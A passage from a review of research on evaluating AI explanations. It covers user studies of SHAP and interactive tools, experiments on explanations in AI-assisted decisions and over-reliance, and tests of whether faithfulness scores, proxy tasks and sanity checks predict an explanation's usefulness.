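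In one example, a model predicts nearly the same price for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620. A user can see that the quality of the first house adds about $22,000 to its predicted price, while the quality of the second subtracts about $14,000. Other features make up the difference. The user can also move along a curve to see how the prediction would change if a house had, say, a different quality rating.

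All 12 participants answered every question from the researchers, as well as their own, after only a brief introduction to the tool. They relied so heavily on interacting with it that they couldn't think how to answer the questions otherwise. One noticed that many small contributions at the end of a chart added up to a substantial part of a prediction, so a more compact explanation showing only the top features would have been misleading.

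Gamut seems to have helped people find answers, but nobody used a non-interactive version for comparison. The participants were also quick to rationalize what they saw without questioning whether it was correct. The researchers had designed the tool and the questions around the same list of capabilities, so participants succeeded by finding information the tool was built to provide. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study had the harder task of realizing that something was wrong.

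In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, two of the five groups used interactive tools from Microsoft and Google. The researchers had expected these tools to make people think more carefully, but the tools didn't lead to accurate answers either, and participants found them more demanding and less usable. The results may differ from Gamut's because of the tools' design, but this experiment had a control group, so it is better evidence on whether interaction in general solves the problem.

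### Novices and experts

More experience doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on the Titanic data. They classified participants as experts or novices using a test of AI knowledge and an interview about their work. They had discarded an earlier round of recruits, most of whom knew less than their test scores suggested and used generative AI during the study.

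Novices treated SHAP as the main source of truth about the data. They studied the charts closely, returned to them before answering questions, and rarely checked them by other means. Experts started with their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts, and often wrote code to check things directly. One expert said that plotting the passengers' ages would be simpler than looking at SHAP values.

The experts' caution didn't give them better answers. Novices got 80.9% of the ten questions right and experts got 74.2%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Several experts also blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. They noticed something odd but dismissed the explanation that had revealed it, which is the reverse of the mistake with the spike at 38. Only two experts correctly recognized that SHAP had exposed the faults, not caused them.

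Experts preferred dense charts and tables that let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions, while novices preferred simple bar charts and found the dense ones cluttered. Both groups were doing the same task, so this is evidence that the audience matters even when the purpose is fixed. But the researchers didn't test whether either group did better with the format it preferred.

### Unfamiliar data and short sessions

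Researchers know what there is to find in an artificial dataset, so they can count even the faults that everyone missed, which they couldn't do on a real project. The faults in the census data were also based on problems that working data scientists had described.

The disadvantage is that Kaur and colleagues' eleven participants knew little about the data, rating their familiarity with it at 2 out of 7 on average. Someone who had prepared the data would probably remember filling in the missing ages with 38, and a colleague could remind them if they didn't. They would also have more to lose from releasing a bad model. On the other hand, the researchers asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income, a question nobody may ask them at work. Data scientists could therefore miss such faults more or less often at work than they did in the study.

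Short sessions probably make the tools look harder to use than they are. Naqvi and colleagues' participants spent only around 20 minutes exploring SHAP's output, and the novices misread the complex charts less often as the session went on. Practice might fix misread axes, but whether it would make people more suspicious is less clear, since people with years of experience also missed warning signs. Several of Hohman and colleagues' participants later tried to get their own teams to adopt Gamut, which they would have used on data they knew. Observing those teams for a few months could have shown which of these problems go away with practice.

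## Experiments on explanations in AI-assisted decisions

The studies of data scientists show that people misread explanations, but most don't show whether they would have decided better without explanations. Experiments on AI-assisted decisions can test this directly. A participant sees a case and an AI system's prediction, sometimes with an explanation, and makes the final decision. The researchers usually know the correct answers, so they can count how many decisions are right.

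### Separating the explanation from the prediction

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to separate it from the effect of the prediction, which often improves decisions by itself. Suppose loan officers judge 65% of applications correctly on their own, and 75% with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. The whole improvement could come from the prediction. Researchers can test this by adding a group that sees the prediction without the chart, or by showing each person the prediction first and the chart afterwards.

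Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two measures that show where any change in accuracy comes from. Agreement with correct advice is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is right. Recovery from wrong advice is how often people reject the AI's answer when it is wrong and choose the right one instead. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, then

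$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{agreement} + (1-p) \times \text{recovery}$$

If an AI is right 60% of the time, people who agree with 80% of its correct answers and recover from 50% of its errors will be right 68% of the time. Suppose an explanation makes them more trusting, so that agreement rises to 90% and recovery falls to 35%. Their accuracy will still be 68%, even though their behavior has changed a lot.

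Low over-reliance doesn't guarantee high recovery, because when a question has several possible answers, someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

### Transparent models and an unusual apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly all the apartments.

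In the first experiment, people who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who couldn't see inside the eight-feature model followed theirs, even though following the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because of the extra bathrooms. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

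The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the model's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

These experiments give some direct support to the strong claim that different purposes need different criteria. Showing people the two-feature model's workings helped them anticipate its predictions but made them worse at correcting a serious mistake. However, this conflict may not be inherent to transparent models, since a one-line warning removed most of the harm.

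### Teams of people and AI

In many early experiments that seemed to favor explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In this situation, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will improve their accuracy, even if they accept it blindly.

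Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either does alone. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive in one task and whether book reviews were positive in another. The third task used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 people completed each version of each task.

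The teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's prediction and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. In the other two tasks, explanations also gave no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence, even when experts wrote them.

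Explanations often increased accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely canceled out. But on book reviews, highlighting words improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may have made them more skeptical of it.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

People may ignore explanations because using them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced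 it could spot the mistake.

Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not noticeably in smaller ones. Checking a route is much quicker than searching a large maze, but saves little time in a small one. When the researchers wrote out the route as a list of directions, over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation. The highlighted and written routes contain the same information, so they would get the same faithfulness score.

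Effort also depended on the reward. Over-reliance fell when the researchers raised the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents. In another version, they used blue to mark the part of the route after the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers had designed them to expose every mistake, which explanations from a real model are not guaranteed to do.

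Fok and Weld (2023) built a general theory on this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to computing problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

The same type of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can settle the question by highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm. But if the AI highlights the positive sentences in a film review, the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer liked the film.

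Even in a maze, whether highlighting a route helps depends on the question. Suppose someone wants to know which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that highlighting the route to the exit the AI chose won't help much, because the person would still have to work out the other two routes. Highlighting the shortest route to each exit would let them compare the lengths.

A person who spots an AI's mistake must also find the right answer. In another of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right 10% of the time, and its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. With this help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach only 55%.

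To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it had also done so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments after their results were published, so knowing which explanations had worked could have influenced their judgment.

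### What the average effect hides

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search found 5,126 papers, and 74 met the criteria for inclusion. These 74 papers contain 106 experiments, which provide 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions.

They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

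Results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to emphasize explanations less. But we'd also expect an average near zero if explanations help in large mazes and mislead people in some other tasks. The results varied enormously, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations work better in particular combinations of circumstances.

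When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (an effect of 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse together than the AI alone (−0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the 73% they would have gotten by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

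*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzes the same 74 papers and suggests that feedback matters too. Explanations were associated with better team performance when participants learned whether their decisions were right, and with worse performance when they didn't. This is only a correlation across experiments. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and their human–AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but the teams did equally well without explanations.

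### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of support in three experiments with university students in technical subjects. Two used RAVEN puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the student chooses the missing panel from eight options.

In one of these experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their own answer after seeing each one. The explanation was either text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. The AI's answer came from the same model as the explanation.

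| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's prediction raised students' accuracy by about 13 points. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. It also didn't help them catch the AI's errors: when the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. However, the experiment had only 27 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Students had also just chosen an answer when the explanation appeared, which may have made them less willing to change it.

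The second experiment avoided this problem by showing the prediction and any explanation together. In it, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. For the four groups with AI help, the researchers picked puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI help were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the groups with it. The four AI groups didn't differ significantly, so again the prediction seems to have provided most of the benefit.

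Students recovered from wrong advice in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%) when they saw language-model explanations, and in 30 of 80 (37.5%) when they instead saw the probability that the AI gave each option. These results do not establish that fluent explanations hide errors, because the differences in recovery across the four AI groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations also came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet, and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group, so the students with explanations may have faced harder puzzles or more convincing mistakes.

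Students didn't fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the students. The rule would have accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

The third experiment had very different results. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

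| Support | Agreement with correct advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with language-model explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of its correct answers and recovered from more of its mistakes. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and at least one is probably a misprint. Separate comparisons between the groups support the accuracy result.

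Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Differences in the explanations' content could also account for the result. For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to discuss every answer option, so students could compare the options instead of reading a case for just one. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who wrote an argument for each wrong option, which could make a mistake harder to spot.

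The probabilities also differed in quality, since ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. With so many differences between the experiments, we can't tell whether the type of task explains the results. The experiments do show that explanations can substantially improve decisions, at least for a small group of students.

### Persuasion and false trust

Language models can write a convincing argument for almost any answer, which could make over-reliance worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Most also saw an explanation from the same model, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

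None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they slowed people down. These results fit Fok and Weld's theory, since an argument about a student's study habits gives the reader little way to check whether the student passed.

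Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge whether answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct. The problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and the researchers chose ones that most participants couldn't solve. Half of the model's answers were correct. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and others saw a summary of the trace. Another group saw an argument for the answer, and another saw arguments for and against it.

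| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but in their results it was highest with no explanation. One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but the increase in correct answers accepted was larger.

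Two-sided arguments had the best results for avoiding mistakes. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues had also tried showing evidence for two competing answers, which didn't significantly improve accuracy. Two-sided explanations are still worth testing in larger experiments, especially since Cohen and colleagues' successful explanations also discussed more than one answer.

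### Is verifiability a general criterion?

These experiments suggest that explanations help most when a problem is hard to solve but the explanation makes the answer easy to check. The reader also needs enough knowledge to check it and a reason to make the effort. Most participants were students or online workers, so trials with working professionals are a better guide to how explanations work for people who know the subject and whose decisions have real consequences.

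In many important decisions, people can do little to check the AI's prediction. For example, no explanation can prove to a loan officer that an applicant will repay over the next three years. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications with the same prediction, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. If relying on the AI is appropriate only when it turns out to be right, then following it was appropriate for one application but not the other, even though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the officer to be right. For such decisions, researchers can use decision theory to calculate the most that any explanation could help.

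Verifiability is also in tension with faithfulness. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important for a single decision, because a route that leads out of a maze is correct regardless of how the AI found it. But the route is only evidence for the answer and doesn't explain how the model works. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses race learns little from evidence that one of its predictions was correct. Fok and Weld limit their theory to decisions about individual cases and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging.

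The criterion could be broadened to cover auditors by saying that a good explanation makes it easier to check whatever the reader needs to check. This might be true for every purpose, but it still depends on context, because nobody can apply it without naming the reader and the claim being checked. It could also rank the same two explanations differently for a loan officer and an auditor, as the strong claim predicts.

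A more serious difficulty is knowing in advance which explanations make checking easier. Fok and Weld classified Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations as not allowing verification, yet Cohen and colleagues later found that different explanations helped students with LSAT questions. If we conclude that those explanations made answers easier to verify just because they helped, the theory would fit any result. To test it, researchers could first measure how long people take to solve each problem and how long they take to check an answer using the explanation. They could then predict which explanations will improve decisions before running the main experiment.

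## Experiments on whether scores and simplified tasks predict usefulness

The case against context-free criteria depends largely on whether scores such as faithfulness and compactness predict which explanations will help people. If the explanations with the best scores helped people most in every task, a bank could just choose the highest-scoring method.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs several explanation methods, a computed score for each, and a measurement of how much each one helps people. The researchers then rank the methods both ways and compare the rankings. A common way to do this is Spearman's rank correlation,

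$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a bank ranks four methods by faithfulness as A, B, C, D, then finds that loan officers decide best with B, followed by A, D and C. Each method is one place off, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Two random rankings of four methods agree at least this well about 21% of the time. With six methods, the correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Most studies compare only a handful of methods, so finding no correlation is weak evidence that none exists.

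### Heatmaps that match what people would mark

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 online participants pictures with an image classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was correct. About half saw pictures from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the others saw pictures of dogs from 120 breeds.

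Some participants also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
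| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images were the most useful explanation on ImageNet, but they made people significantly less accurate on dogs. A third of the pictures were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left these out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the datasets, similar images gave the best results on dogs too. So the ranking of explanations depended on the mix of pictures as well as their subject.

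The researchers then scored the GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps in three standard ways, all of which compare the heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In the other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

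This result is a weak test of automated scores, though people often cite it against them. The researchers correlated scores across pictures for one method at a time, so they didn't compare two rankings of methods. They used only pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the result can't show whether a better heatmap helps people catch mistakes. About two people judged each picture with each kind of heatmap, so the accuracy for a picture was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and that much noise could hide a real relationship.

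The scores also measure plausibility more than faithfulness. As *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may use different features than people would, so a heatmap that misses the object may still be accurate.

### The same heatmaps on three sets of pictures

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, came closer to a fair test. They recruited 1,150 online workers and compared six attribution methods, using scores that do measure faithfulness. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's output and a heatmap, then predicted the output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Other participants studied the same pictures without heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps calculated without the model.

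Each of the three sets of pictures had its own model. The first model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. The second sorted leaves from two plant families by fine details that most people don't know about. The third often confused two species of fox. The table gives people's accuracy with each heatmap divided by their accuracy without one, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

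| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Calculated without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient tied for last place on huskies and for first place on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because its scattered dots work well for showing that a model uses leaf veins but make it hard to see that a model uses the whole background. GradCAM produces large blobs, which have the opposite strengths. No heatmap helped on foxes. Knowing that the model uses the ears doesn't help much if both species have similar ears and the heatmap doesn't show which aspect of them matters.

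Faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness. The main score, from a deletion test, had a weak and possibly negative correlation with usefulness, and two other faithfulness scores did no better. But with only six methods per set of pictures, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate positive correlation.

Participants predicted the model's output in all three scenarios, although the paper describes the scenarios as detecting bias, learning an expert strategy and understanding failures. The scenarios differed in the model and the pictures, so the results show that usefulness depends on what the model has learned. They are not strong support for the claim that different purposes need different criteria, because the participants' task never changed.

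In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where people checked labels, a heatmap calculated without the model was about as useful as GradCAM. In the experiment where people predicted the model's behavior on huskies and wolves, such a heatmap was worse than all six real methods. This suggests that faithfulness matters more for understanding a model than for checking its answers, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

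### Making explanations wrong on purpose

Methods such as GradCAM and SmoothGrad differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so it is hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness by comparing them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were. They invented a time series classification task so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. The 200 participants learned from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, then predicted the model's outputs.

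People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

This is some of the best evidence for faithfulness as a general criterion, because it shows that explanations that badly misrepresent the model harm people's understanding. It may also explain why other studies find so little correlation. If most popular methods are about equally faithful, the remaining differences may be too small to matter to people. A score could then rule out bad explanations well but be useless for choosing among the rest.

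### Predicting what a model will do

Both of these experiments measured simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. It is one of the most common proxy tasks because it doesn't require experts or a real decision. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested it with 32 undergraduates, using one model that classifies movie reviews and another that predicts income from census data.

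Their experiment had two versions. In forward simulation, students predicted the model's output for new cases, studied explanations of other cases, then predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do if certain words or values changed. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

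The researchers compared LIME with three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always produces the same output. Prototype shows a similar training case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
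|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Prototype was the worst explanation for one task and the best for the other, the kind of reversal the strong claim predicts. But each figure is uncertain by roughly 8 to 12 points either way, so the true ranking might be the same for both tasks.

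When the researchers instead grouped the results by type of data, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 points on census data and only 1.0 point on reviews. The census result was the only significant improvement in that analysis. Since each analysis made ten comparisons, we'd expect about one significant result across the two by chance alone. Colin and colleagues also object that people always saw the explanations second, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

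A correct explanation can fail to help people predict what a model will do. In one example, the model classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that result. The students had to predict the model's output after "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Anchor's rule only covers reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict that the model would classify the new version as negative.

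Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the census data, the combined explanations had one of the highest average ratings, 5.1, but improved prediction accuracy by only 0.3 points. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy users more than none, whether or not it is correct. If so, beating no explanation, a common comparison for new methods, is weak evidence of a method's quality.

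### From a proxy task to a decision

Simulatability is a good proxy only if explanations that help people predict a model also help them use it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this by giving two groups of online workers nearly the same materials but different tasks. Everyone saw photos of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

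In the proxy task, 183 people were told how much fat a meal contained and predicted whether the AI would say the fat content was above a certain percentage. In the real task, 102 people judged for themselves whether the fat content was above that percentage, most of them with the AI's advice and both types of explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
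| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results on the proxy task did not predict that showing people similar meals would help them recover from the AI's mistakes much better than showing a list of ingredients. People's preferences in the real task did not predict this either, since most preferred the list. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

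They suspect that attention explains the difference. In the proxy task, people have to study the explanation because they have nothing else to go on, whereas someone judging a meal can skim the explanation and accept the advice. A small follow-up study fits this idea. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task.

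The experiment compared only two explanations, so it can't show how often proxy tasks mislead. A designer who had ignored accuracy and followed people's preferences in the proxy task would have chosen the better explanation, though this may be a coincidence. The real task was also fairly artificial. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues count the experiment's online workers as proxies for users with real expertise.

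### Randomizing a model's weights

Some explanation methods fail a much more basic test than whether they help people. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend at all on what a model has learned. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses to combine its inputs. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backward, and made a new heatmap at each step. A method that explains the model should produce a very different heatmap once the weights are random.

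The gradient of a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so randomizing the weights necessarily changes an explanation based on the gradient. In the experiments on neural networks, the plain gradient and GradCAM passed this test, since their heatmaps changed with the weights. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap throughout the randomization. The heatmaps from the methods that failed looked most like the output of an edge detector.

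The signs of Integrated Gradients' attributions changed almost as soon as the researchers began the randomization, but the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several groups of layers. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmap for an explanation of a working model.

The researchers also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the training examples and did no better than guessing on new ones, yet some of their heatmaps still looked reasonable.

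This test is a convincing context-free criterion, because a heatmap that does not depend on the model is poorly suited to any purpose that concerns the model. However, passing proves very little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also pass. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label.

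### Finding bad labels and misleading cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later put faults into models and checked whether attribution methods revealed them (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020). They trained one model on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest background. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. They trained another model with the wrong labels on 10% of its pictures. Heatmaps for those pictures looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

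The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognizing dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, outputs and heatmaps, and rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. They rejected the models trained on bad labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that the outputs were wrong.

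The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most people noticed that the heatmaps highlighted unexpected areas, but some recommended the model anyway. So a heatmap can score well for revealing a fault without convincing everyone to reject the model.

Those testers could see the suspicious backgrounds in the pictures, but engineers often don't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that relies on a hospital's tag to detect arthritis in X-rays. If an engineer only inspects X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps may show no sign of the problem.

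The researchers randomly chose which of 200 people to warn about possible misleading cues. Some people saw a heatmap, others saw the most influential training pictures, and another group saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as a striped pattern, affects the output. A control group saw only the model's outputs.

| Median rating of the flawed model | No warning | Warning |
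|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The paper concludes that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, because people who saw explanations rated the flawed model significantly lower than people who didn't. But a median rating of 3 is only neutral, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound model a 3. Only TCAV with a warning led people to reject the flawed model, which makes sense because TCAV can only test for a cue that someone has already thought of.

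The paper's computed scores also show that a method can score well for the wrong reason. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test, was the best of four attribution methods at highlighting a tag that the model relied on. But it also tended to highlight the tag more than the other methods did when the model ignored it. An engineer who used it to confirm a suspicion that the model relied on the tag would probably find support even if the suspicion was wrong.

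*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. But its evidence is a computed score, so it doesn't show that an engineer would notice those cues. These debugging studies used image classifiers that are small by current standards, but the experts in Naqvi and colleagues' 2026 study had similar trouble with SHAP explanations of tabular data.

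### Were the scores to blame?

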